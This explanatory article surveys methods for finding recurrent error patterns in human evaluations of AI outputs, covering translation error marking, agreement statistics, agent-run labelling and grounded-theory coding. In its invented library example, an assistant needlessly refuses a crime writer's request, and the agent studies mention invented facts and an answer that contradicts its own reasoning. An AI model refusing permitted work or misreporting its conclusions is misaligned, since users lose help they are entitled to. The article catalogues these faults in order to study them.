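# Identifying recurrent error patterns in human evaluations of AI outputs

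## What is a recurrent error pattern, and whose error is it?

A recurrent error pattern, in the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), is a group of cases that people can describe and in which errors are clearly more frequent than overall. For example, a chatbot has an error pattern if it gets a third of its dates wrong while nine in ten of its answers are right, but not if it just gets a single date wrong. Users who know about the pattern can check the dates, and developers can look into why the chatbot gets them wrong. The search for such patterns often begins with human judgement, because there may be no automatic test of whether a summary, a picture or a piece of advice is any good.

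The evaluator is the person who judges an output, and may be an expert, a paid crowd worker or an ordinary user. One form of judgement is a rating, which puts a number on an output. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators scored 100 pieces of AI writing from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities. Another is a choice between two outputs shown side by side, which annotators made for 30 pairs in a separate part of the same study. Marking individual faults gives more detail. The annotators for *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) marked every faulty stretch of text and labelled it an incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading or other. Evaluators can also write a failure report, a free-text description of how or why an output failed. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors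 With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021), a crowd worker thought an image classifier had missed a pair of glasses because they were rimless and reflective. Finally, evaluators can label the runs of an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps, by reading the record of what it did and noting where it went wrong.

### One-off errors and patterns

Any system that handles enough cases will make some random, one-off errors. Cabrera and colleagues distinguish these from systematic failures, which they define as groups of cases that share a semantic feature and on which the system errs significantly more often than it does across the whole dataset.

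This makes AI errors harder to diagnose than ordinary software bugs. A single bug report can be enough for a programmer to find and fix the faulty code, often with the help of a stack trace, which lists what the program was doing when it crashed. A wrong output from a trained model comes with no such record, and a developer needs many examples of the same problem before concluding that it is real. The glasses classifier was right more than 99% of the time, so if it missed one person in thin frames, the frames may not have been the cause.

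### Two ways to be wrong

The errors discussed so far have all been the model's, but evaluators make mistakes too. Any judgement of an output therefore falls into one of four cases.

| | Evaluator judges it right | Evaluator judges it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | Misjudgement: a good output rejected |
| **Output is wrong** | Misjudgement: a fault missed | A fault caught |

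The bottom row holds the model's errors, whether or not anyone noticed them. The evaluator's wrong verdicts, or misjudgements, lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Both kinds of error can follow patterns. For example, a model may keep inventing citations, and evaluators may keep accepting answers that sound confident. The bottom-left cell includes both kinds of error, because the model has made a mistake and the evaluator has accepted it.

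Research on how people use AI calls the two kinds of misjudgement overreliance and underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and underreliance as rejecting correct ones. Liao's talk slides, *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, include nearly the same table, but it records whether a person adopts or rejects the output instead of how they judge it. The difference matters a little because a person can doubt an answer and still use it.

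*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that provides real numbers for the cells. In it, 162 people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model. Assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the published averages for accuracy and acceptance give roughly these counts per 100 answers.

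| What the evaluators saw | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 64 | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| Three paragraphs | 59 | 11 | 6 | 24 |
| AI explanation | 69 | 1 | 18 | 12 |

Overall accuracy with the three kinds of help was 86%, 83% and 81%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Accuracy alone would not have shown that people with the AI explanation accepted around 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for those with the full article and 19% for those with the paragraphs.

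Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives a way to describe what happened. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work. Let $H$ be the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator catches and $F$ the share of right outputs that the evaluator wrongly rejects. Then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right],$$

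where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve (one half becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). The first number, $d'$, measures how well someone tells wrong from right. The second, $c$, measures how reluctant they are to call anything wrong. For the three groups above, $d'$ comes to about 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, while $c$ comes to about 0.4, 0.1 and 1.2. These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that the AI explanation did little to people's ability to tell right from wrong and a great deal to their willingness to say "wrong". It also follows that a test should not score caught errors alone. An evaluator who rejected everything would get full marks.

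All of this depends on knowing which outputs are wrong. Irons and colleagues knew because they planted the errors. The model's own answers were all correct, so they prompted it to write plausible false ones. Their results are therefore evidence about evaluators, not about which mistakes the model makes without such prompting. In ordinary use, errors aren't planted, so a verdict of "wrong" may belong in either cell of the right-hand column.

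### When nobody is wrong

Some disagreements between annotators don't belong in the table. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. In a sample of these disagreements, the most common source was length, which played a part in 38% and 44% of cases respectively. For example, one prompt asked whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and it is hard to see how preferring either could be a mistake. Factual errors and garbled output played a part in 14% and 24% of cases, so not all the disagreements were matters of taste.

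Calling something an error, rather than a matter of preference, requires a standard. Translators have had to be strict about this because clients pay for translations and argue about them. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working glossary for a system of marking translation faults, defines an error as the violation of a rule of good writing or translation "according to specifications". By that definition, the long necklace answer is an error only if the company running the chatbot has told it to keep answers under 100 words, in which case it is an error even if every evaluator likes it.

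An evaluator whose verdict differs from everyone else's may have a good reason for it, and counting votes won't reveal that. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes annotation errors, where someone chose a label for an invalid reason, from human label variation, where people chose different labels for valid reasons. To separate the two, annotators explained each label and then, in a second round, judged whether each explanation was valid. Not every invalid verdict belongs to a pattern, because patterns of misjudgement have systematic causes and some errors are random. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates random disagreement, caused by tiredness or inattention, from systematic disagreement, caused by stable biases or unclear instructions.

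### Coverage and error ratio

Once it is settled which outputs are wrong, two numbers describe how much a group of cases matters. Both come from Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, who needed to decide which patterns were worth teaching to users. Let $D_w$ be all the wrong outputs, $D_c$ all the correct ones, and $G$ the group in question, with bars meaning "the number of". Then

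$$\text{coverage}(G) = \frac{|G \cap D_w|}{|D_w|}, \qquad \text{error ratio}(G) = \frac{|G \cap D_w|}{|G \cap D_c|}.$$

Coverage is the share of all errors that falls inside the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of correct ones.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Its overall error rate, or base rate, is 10%. Suppose 80 of the answers involve dates, and 30 of those 80 are wrong. Coverage is 30/100, or 30%. The error ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. The error rate within the group is 30/80, or 37.5%, nearly four times the base rate. (An error ratio of 0.6 is easy to misread as "60% wrong". To turn a ratio $r$ into a rate, divide it by $1 + r$.)

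Here is the same chatbot with two other groups added.

| Group | Answers | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 0.11 | 10% |
| Longer than one sentence | 700 | 75 | 75% | 0.12 | 10.7% |
| Involving dates | 80 | 30 | 30% | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| Dates of medieval Swedish kings | 4 | 3 | 3% | 3 | 75% |

The long answers have excellent coverage, but only because most answers are long. They are wrong about as often as other answers, so a warning about them would be useless. The questions about Swedish kings have a very high error ratio, but someone who stopped asking them would avoid only three errors in a hundred, and with four cases the ratio may be luck. Dates have reasonably good coverage and a reasonably high error ratio, so they are worth knowing about.

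The right threshold for the error ratio depends on the use. A ratio of 0.33 means that one answer in four is wrong. Stringham and colleagues think this might be too low to bother users with in general but could still deserve attention in medical diagnosis. They used a threshold of 0.5 for their own analysis. However, a fixed threshold can flag every group. When they sorted mathematics questions from a well-known benchmark by subject, GPT-3.5-turbo, a model long since surpassed, exceeded the threshold in every subject. That is good reason not to trust the model with mathematics, but it doesn't single out any subject. The definition of a systematic failure compares a group with the whole, so the subjects could not all have qualified, because they cannot all be worse than their own average.

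People file failure reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports contain no correct outputs and can't be used to calculate an error rate. Cabrera and colleagues give the example of many users reporting that a classifier missed their clear-framed glasses. The classifier may still get most clear frames right, at about the same rate as dark ones, but nobody can know without finding cases it got right.

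### Embeddings and Cohen's kappa

Two tools come up constantly in this work. The first, the embedding, helps group comments that describe similar things in different words. If one user writes that the system missed "thin frames" and another that it missed "wire rims", a search for either phrase won't find both. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a longer text or an image, arranged so that similar items lie close together. With only two numbers each, "frames" might be (0.9, 0.1), "rims" (0.8, 0.2) and "helmet" (0.1, 0.9). The distance from "frames" to "rims" is about 0.14, and from "frames" to "helmet" about 1.13. Real embeddings are much longer. Cabrera and colleagues used 300 numbers for each phrase, then reduced these to two to plot the phrases on a screen. "Frames" landed near "glasses" and "lenses", with "helmet" and "hat" together in another area. Closeness is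 a good way to propose a group, but it isn't evidence that the group has a high error rate. Establishing that still requires counting errors.

The second tool measures whether evaluators agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who both say "right" nearly every time will agree often without paying any attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

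where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share to expect by chance. Say two evaluators each judge 100 answers. Both call 70 right and 15 wrong. Of the other 15, the first evaluator alone calls 5 wrong, and the second alone calls 10 wrong. They agree on 85%. The first says "wrong" 20% of the time and the second 25%, so by chance they would agree on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65 of the answers. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

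Kappa behaves badly when one verdict dominates, which is awkward, since in most evaluations errors are rare. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, has a striking case. Scores for the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11, because nearly all the scores fell in one category. Agreement also depends on what the evaluators have to judge. For an AI agent system that *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes, annotators reached 0.63 on whether answers were complete but only 0.12 to 0.27 on relevance, clarity of structure and keeping to scope. (These figures use Fleiss's kappa, a relative for more than two raters.)

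Raters can reach a high kappa by sharing a misjudgement as well as by sharing an insight. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had three language models diagnose why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.755 to 0.781, but with the verdict that two human raters had settled on at only 0.524 to 0.597. The models all tended to see conceptual gaps that the humans did not. The human verdict is also open to doubt, because the two raters had initially agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.588.

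### From single failures to patterns

The idea of using crowds to find a model's errors goes back at least to 2011, when *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, described a game for finding "unknown unknowns", cases where a model is confident and wrong. Their main example was a classifier used to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Such pages make up less than 0.1% of the web, so a checker sampling pages at random could read thousands without finding one the classifier had missed. Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that would fool the classifier. Trusted judges checked the submissions, and the payment, up to 50 cents a page, rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake.

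In an early version of the game, players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, since these were easy to find. The designers therefore split the two kinds of error into separate tasks. In the final version, 27% of the hate-speech submissions exposed an error, compared with 9% of the pages in a conventional sample spread across the classifier's confidence levels. Neither figure measures how often the classifier went wrong in normal use, because the players were looking for errors and the sample deliberately included many doubtful cases. In about a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless.

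Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether these failures had anything in common. They trained a new model only on cases the players had found, then tested it on others it had not seen. It did well, which it would not have done if the failures were random. So the errors had patterns, but the researchers did not describe them.

Cabrera and colleagues describe two earlier systems for finding patterns in failures. Pandora grouped cases and built a decision tree of the features associated with failure, and Patterned Beat the Machine used workers' labels to train a classifier that looked for more failures of the same kind. Cabrera and colleagues collected failure reports, including 163 for the glasses classifier, and grouped them by meaning in a visual tool called Deblinder, where developers could form hypotheses about patterns and test them on new images. In 2022 Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues,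 in *What Should You Know?*, noted that existing methods for image recognition still mostly identified unknown unknowns, and set out to characterise them, again with people doing part of the work.

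## What must evaluators record for a pattern to become visible?

To find an error pattern, people need records that show what the faulty cases have in common. Suppose evaluators score each of a chatbot's 1,000 answers from 1 to 5. Developers can compare the average with last month's and, if they kept the questions, see which subjects score badly. But the scores don't show what was wrong with the answers. A score of 2 might mean an invented date or a rude tone, which a developer would fix in very different ways. A vote between two answers preserves even less, because it records only which one the evaluator preferred, even if both contain the same invented date.

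Evaluators can instead mark the fault itself, noting its location, type and severity. Translators have the most experience of this.

### Marking faults in text

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a system for marking translation faults that dates from 2014. An evaluator, usually a professional translator, compares the translation with the original, highlights each faulty stretch of text (a span), and gives it a category and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score, so the evaluator never has to pick a number. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, give the standard version:

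$$\text{MQM score} = 5 \times (\text{major errors}) + (\text{minor errors}).$$

Lower is better. Some versions also give different weights to different categories.

In an invented example, a German doctor's surgery tells its patients it will be closed on Friday and asks them to bring their insurance card and a list of their medicines to the next appointment. The machine translation reads: "The surgery will be open on Friday. Please bring to the next appointment your insurance card."

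| Fault | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| List of medicines missing | Accuracy: omission | Major | 5 |
| "bring to the next appointment your insurance card" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |

The translation's error total is 11. A translation with eleven minor grammar errors would have the same total, so only the list of marked errors distinguishes the two.

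The weights are a convention, and others exist. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main evaluation campaigns. For software that predicts error spans, WMT (2026) starts from 100 and subtracts 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. The surgery's letter would get 77.5. On the scale that WMT's human evaluators now use, that counts as "good", needing only light proofreading, even though the letter could lead patients to turn up on Friday by mistake.

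MQM is demanding. Its core version has 8 categories and 36 subcategories, and the full version has about 200. Popov and colleagues complain that some of these overlap ("date format" and "date/time", for instance), while common faults, such as saying the same thing twice, have no category. WMT therefore mostly uses a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which evaluators mark error spans as minor or major without categorizing them, then score the passage from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators in the 2025 campaign used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two.

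For 2026, WMT adopted contrastive ESA, which shows several translations of the same text side by side. It also has a "missing" tag for omissions, since evaluators can't highlight text that isn't there. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on translations from English into Japanese. When evaluators saw three translations at once instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and their scores differed less from one another. However, they also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so time per marked error fell by only 13%, compared with 31% per passage. This hardly matters for ranking systems, but finding patterns depends on the marked errors.

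Dropping the categories can also make error patterns harder to identify. After the 2025 campaign, a translation researcher tried to use the English–Serbian marks to find out what kinds of errors the systems made, but couldn't. Evaluators had left some nonexistent words unmarked and highlighted some correct passages. Elsewhere, they had marked every word as an error because the system had used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, then scored these passages anywhere from 10 to 90. The researcher had to re-annotate 40 documents from scratch. A "wrong alphabet" category would have made those passages easy to set aside, though it would not have prevented the careless marking.

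### The same form in different hands

Popov and colleagues took the opposite approach, using better-qualified evaluators and no time pressure. Thirteen professional translators marked errors in English–Russian translations, using five severity levels and ten main categories (four for meaning and six for form). A second, in-house group, who had good English but not necessarily any translation experience, used ordinary ESA.

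| Evaluators | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own, using ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house group, using ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, using the new form | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The in-house translators filled in the same form as WMT's evaluators but marked five times as many errors, so the form can't explain most of the difference. The translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's evaluators had found, while WMT's evaluators marked only 21% of the translators'. The missing marks weren't all trivial, and the translators marked 1.74 major errors per passage compared with 0.22 for WMT's evaluators. Some of the extra marks may be fussiness, since there is no independent count of the true errors, but the 90% overlap suggests that the translators weren't simply marking different things.

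Their more detailed record also showed a pattern. Total error severity was statistically indistinguishable between a human translation and the two best machine systems. But the translators had also rated accuracy and fluency separately, out of 100. The machines scored higher on accuracy (83.7 and 82.4, against 80.8 for the human), while the human scored higher on fluency (87.1, against 84.1 and 78.8 for the machines). A developer who saw only the total would not know whether to work on accuracy or fluency.

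*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared marks from the 2025 campaign and found that evaluators agreed more about major errors than about minor ones. A pattern of small stylistic faults therefore needs more evidence than a pattern of mistranslations. The study also found that people agreed with each other about which spans were faulty more than language models agreed with people.

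### Marking regions of images

Evaluators can click on errors in an image, just as they can highlight errors in text. Liang, He and colleagues (2024) collected such marks on about 18,000 generated images for *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*. Evaluators clicked on places that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt. They also marked the words of the prompt that the image had ignored or got wrong, and scored the image as a whole.

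The clicks become a heat map in three steps. Software draws a small disc around each click. It then gives every point of the image a 1 if it lies inside one of an evaluator's discs and a 0 if it doesn't. Finally, it averages over the evaluators:

$$H(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i(x),$$

where $m_i(x)$ is evaluator $i$'s 1 or 0 at point $x$. Say the prompt asks for a cat beside two candles, and the image has one candle and a cat with five legs. If all three evaluators click on the extra leg, the map has the value 1 there. If only one of them dislikes the shadow under the candle, it has the value 0.33 there. The second candle has no location, so the evaluators mark the word "two" in the prompt, which does the same job as WMT's "missing" tag.

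A heat map shows where the fault is in one image, but adding up thousands of maps would mostly show that faults occur where the subject of the picture usually is. To discover that a model draws legs badly, someone also has to record that the highlighted region is a leg.

### Video and speech

When the source is a recording, there is also the question of what the evaluator sees and hears. In WMT's speech category, evaluators play a short video and mark faults in the written translation of its speech. When Zouhar and colleagues showed one translation at a time, evaluators took longer on passages from videos (100 seconds on average) than on news (81 seconds).

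An error marked in a translation can also come from the transcript it was based on. In 2025 even the best systems got their lowest scores on speech, which Kocmi and colleagues attributed to faulty automatic transcripts. If the transcript has "fifteen" where the speaker said "fifty", the evaluator will mark the translation as wrong even if it is faithful to the transcript. The 2026 test data include both the raw transcript and a corrected one, so an analyst can tell transcription errors from translation errors.

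For video of physical actions, the choice of frames affects what evaluators can judge. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) studied robots controlled directly by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. Frames from just before and after a movement show whether an arm reached its target, but not whether it picked something up, because its closed fingers may be empty. For grasps, they added frames of the lift that followed.

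### Labelling the steps of an agent's run

The simplest record of an agent's run is whether it succeeded, but this can hide errors made along the way. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that answered a trivia question correctly despite eight wasted search cycles and one agent answering "yes" to a question when its own reasoning pointed to "no". Step-level labelling, in which the evaluator judges each step separately, picks up such faults, which are common. Du and colleagues found at least one failed action in half of the robots' successful attempts. On one set of tasks, the robot succeeded 98% of the time, although only 50% of its actions achieved their aim.

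Evaluators first have to decide what a step is. It could be a message, a single tool use, or a whole cycle of thinking, searching and reading the result. Annotrace is a program that turns logs in six formats into nested lists of steps. By default, it doesn't select a step that contains smaller ones, so that evaluators won't label the same work twice. The choice of unit changes the error rate because it changes the number of cases. For example, an action is a single movement command in one of the robot benchmarks and a whole block of movements with one purpose in another, so a failure rate of 20% per action doesn't mean the same thing in both.

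Huang and colleagues checked their program against an earlier project in which researchers had used a purpose-built tool to divide 40 runs into 235 steps, and the program reproduced all of them. This is good evidence that it divides runs consistently, but not that anyone labels the steps correctly. On labelling, they report that two language models gave the same answer 91% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. These figures are based on only 22 answers from six runs, and the models differed on two. No people took part in the comparison, and models can make the same mistake.

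### Intentions and boundary rules

Even with the right unit, a step can be hard to judge in isolation. A robot arm that stops a centimetre above a cup may have failed to grasp it, or the step may only have been to move closer. Du and colleagues had the robot state the intention behind every action. They then used GPT-6 Astra as a machine judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person, and compared its verdicts with human labels for 400 actions. The judge and the human labels agreed 79% of the time on whether an action had worked. Agreement fell to 25% when the researchers withheld the intentions, because the judge then called most actions unverifiable.

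The judge worked from a codebook, a written list of error categories with definitions, boundary rules and examples. The boundary rules cover cases that could fit more than one category. A failure is a grasp failure if the robot no longer holds the object, and an alignment failure if the robot still holds it but has put it in the wrong place. A tool missing its target is also an alignment failure, but a tool touching the target and doing nothing is an effect failure. Without such rules, two careful evaluators could sort the same failures into different categories and see different patterns.

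These rules can also hide a pattern. The codebook has a category for wrong choices, such as pressing key 7 after announcing key 3. If the robot announces key 7 and presses it, the action counts as a success, even if the task required key 3. Du and colleagues report that wrong choices made up 0.2% of failed actions, which shows only that the robot does what it announces. They take this as evidence that the model reliably picks the right objects, but evaluators would record a success every time the robot formed the wrong plan and carried it out.

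Allowing only one label per failure also loses information. When the human evaluators reviewed their disagreements with the judge, they accepted its answer in most cases. Often an action had two faults, such as a shallow grip that also tipped the object over, and the evaluator and the judge had each labeled a different one. Counting the accepted answers as correct raises agreement above 90%, but the original figures are safer to use because the evaluators had seen the judge's answers by the time they accepted them.

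### Where did the failure begin?

Someone repairing an agent wants to know which step ruined the run. The first visible mistake is the obvious candidate, but it may have been harmless. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. In symbols, this is

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}.$$

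Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3, and a fact-checking agent fails to catch it at step 5. The run was still recoverable until step 5, so an evaluator who records where a run becomes unrecoverable would mark step 5. Over many such runs, that evaluator would find a pattern of bad checking, while one who records the first mistake would find a pattern of invented facts. Both patterns are real, but they need different fixes.

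The definition requires evaluators to imagine every way a run might have continued, which nobody can do in full. Three people with at least a year's experience of building such systems labelled 220 failed runs independently, then settled doubtful cases by discussion. Before the discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does.

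They also needed to see what each agent had received, not just what it produced. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the 184 failures in an earlier collection that kept only the outputs. On their own data, an automatic method found the step where a failure began 30% of the time when it was given the inputs and the description of the system, up from 17% without them. But the new collection, like failure reports, leaves out the successful runs, of which there were 160. If many failures begin at a search step, the agents may be bad at searching, or they may just search more often than they do anything else.

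### What the detail costs

| Record | Time or price | Who did it | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans with severity (WMT 2025) | 23 to 101 seconds per passage, depending on language | Mostly translators, linguists and selected crowd workers | The kind of fault |
| Spans with category and five severities (Popov and colleagues) | 6.3 minutes per passage | Translators who had passed tests and interviews | Nothing obvious, but it covers few passages |
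| One label per robot action (Du and colleagues) | $26 for 400 actions | GPT-6 Astra | Second faults and bad plans |
| Step where failure became inevitable (Chen and colleagues) | Three rounds of review | Experienced developers | Mistakes that the agents could still have corrected |

The most thorough record may not be the best use of money. Given the times and error counts above, in ten hours WMT's evaluators would make roughly 690 marks, the in-house group 810 and the professional translators 440. The professionals also earned twice the in-house group's hourly wage. For a common and glaring fault, a quick look at a thousand passages is probably better than a thorough look at fewer. But more passages won't reveal a kind of fault that quick readers consistently overlook.

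Machine judges can lower the cost of labeling. Du and colleagues trained a small open model on GPT-6 Astra's labels, and it judged the 400 actions for 79 cents. It matched the human label for the type of failure 74% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Which outputs do evaluators see?

Evaluators can record faults only in the outputs they look at, however detailed their form is. If a chatbot gets a date wrong in 3% of its answers, a random sample of 50 answers has about a 19% chance of containing at least three wrong dates, while a sample of 200 has about a 94% chance. Finding rare patterns requires very large random samples or a deliberate search, like the game for finding missed hate speech.

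WMT's 2025 campaign shows how much selection can happen before a person reads anything. For news, speech and social media, the organisers used a model to estimate how hard each document was to translate, and kept the hardest. They couldn't do this for fiction because they had too few stories. Fiction then got the highest scores, and Kocmi and colleagues mention the missing filter as one possible reason. Someone who saw the scores but not how the documents were chosen might conclude that machines are especially good at translating fiction.

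To save effort, the organisers then gave evaluators only the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. This makes sense for ranking systems, but it makes the faults they share harder to find. If every system mistranslates an idiom in the same way, the translations look alike, and the passage is likely to be left out. For the two language pairs that used MQM, evaluators also saw no more than 12 sentences of a document at a time, which makes it hard to notice a name whose spelling changes between the beginning and the end.

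Automatic scores then determined which systems people would evaluate, usually about 18 or 19 per language pair. The system with the best automatic scores for all but one language pair did considerably worse with human evaluators, perhaps because its developers had trained it on similar scores. People might never have evaluated a system that translated well but got low automatic scores. The organisers planned to drop this step for 2026, and Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system.

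An uneven sample can also make one source's pattern look general. Du and colleagues analysed 12,163 failed robot actions across 12 benchmarks and found that robots recovered from 58% of them. However, 82% of the failures came from a single benchmark, so the overall recovery rate largely reflects that benchmark. Because they recorded each action's source, they could also break the failures down by benchmark. Failed grasps were the most common fault in nine of the ten benchmarks without touch-based tasks. In the two with such tasks, where robots had to fit parts together precisely, alignment errors were the most common.

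## How do raw notes become categories of error?

The robot study had a codebook ready, with categories such as grasp failure and alignment failure. Evaluators of a new kind of output usually have no such list. They have a pile of notes and must work out the categories themselves. The usual method comes from grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967 as a way to build theories out of interviews and observations instead of testing theories chosen beforehand. It starts with open coding, which means writing free notes on each case, and continues with axial coding, which means grouping the notes into categories. ("Coding" has nothing to do with programming here.)

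### Ten notes about a library assistant

In this invented example, a public library has an AI assistant on its website. A librarian reads its answers until finding ten faulty ones, writes a note on each, and sums up each note in a few words.

| | Note | Open code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says we open at 9 on Sundays. We're closed on Sundays. | Wrong opening hours |
| 2 | User wanted large-print books on Roman Britain. None of these are large print. | Ignored large print |
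| 3 | Says loans can be renewed six times. It's three. | Wrong renewal limit |
| 4 | Recommends a novel that doesn't exist. | Nonexistent book |
| 5 | Asked for a children's book under 100 pages. Suggests one with 340. | Ignored page limit |
| 6 | Right about the fine, but takes four paragraphs. | Too long |
| 7 | Sends user to the café, which shut in spring. | Old café information |
| 8 | User had already reset her PIN. Tells her to reset her PIN. | Ignored what user had tried |
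| 9 | Quotes a newspaper review that nobody wrote. | Nonexistent review |
| 10 | Gives the phone number we had last year. | Old phone number |

The open codes deliberately stay close to the notes. A librarian who labeled six notes "hallucination" would lose the difference between an old phone number and a nonexistent novel at the first step.

For the axial coding, the librarian sorts the codes into five groups: out of date (7 and 10), wrong fact (1 and 3), made up (4 and 9), ignored request (2, 5 and 8) and too long (6). The librarian could instead sort them by subject, such as opening hours or book recommendations, which would help the library decide which web pages to rewrite but would be less useful to a developer.

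The librarian writes a codebook from these groups, and a second librarian uses it to label the same ten answers without seeing the first one's labels. A real trial should use new answers, because these ten shaped the categories. The two librarians agree on seven. The first called the Sunday hours and the renewal limit wrong facts, but the second thinks both used to be true and calls them out of date. They also disagree about the nonexistent novel, which the second files under wrong facts. Given how often each of them used each category, chance would produce 22% agreement, so kappa is about 0.62.

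The librarians use the three disagreements to revise their categories. Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a wrong opening time was ever right, so they merge "out of date" into "wrong fact". For the novel, they need a rule for where one category ends and another begins.

| Category | Definition | Boundary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Says something false about a real thing | If the thing doesn't exist, use "made up" |
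| Made up | Presents a book, person or document that doesn't exist | A real book with the wrong author is a wrong fact |
| Ignored request | Overlooks something the user said | Applies even if every statement is true |
| Too long | Spends over 150 words on a question with a one-line answer | Doesn't apply to lists the user asked for |

In one of the next ten faulty answers, the assistant refuses to recommend a history of poisons to a crime writer. This fits none of the existing categories, so the librarians add "needless refusal" and recheck the first ten answers for it, but find none. The third ten answers require no new categories, so the librarians stop there and count the errors in each.

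| Category | First ten | Second ten | Third ten | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 40% |
| Ignored request | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 30% |
| Made up | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 13% |
| Too long | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 13% |
| Needless refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3% |

These are categories of error but not yet error patterns, because the table leaves out the correct answers. Suppose the librarians read 200 answers to find the 30 faulty ones. If 30 of the 200 were about opening hours and services, and those contained nine of the 12 wrong facts, the library has found a pattern, because 30% of the answers on that topic contain a wrong fact, compared with 6% of all answers.

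### When is it safe to stop reading?

Qualitative researchers call the point at which new cases add no categories "saturation." The librarians' single batch without a new category is weak evidence of it. If a kind of fault they haven't yet found makes up 5% of all faults, there is a 60% chance that ten faulty answers contain no example of it, and a 21% chance that thirty don't.

In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned saturation into a stopping rule for AutoTraceGT, a program that uses language models to do the coding. The program reads 30 agent runs at a time and stops once new categories have made up less than a fifth of the changes to the codebook for two rounds in a row. It can therefore stop while the codebook is still growing slowly. In 12 trials on software tasks, the median share of new categories in the final round was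 5.6%.

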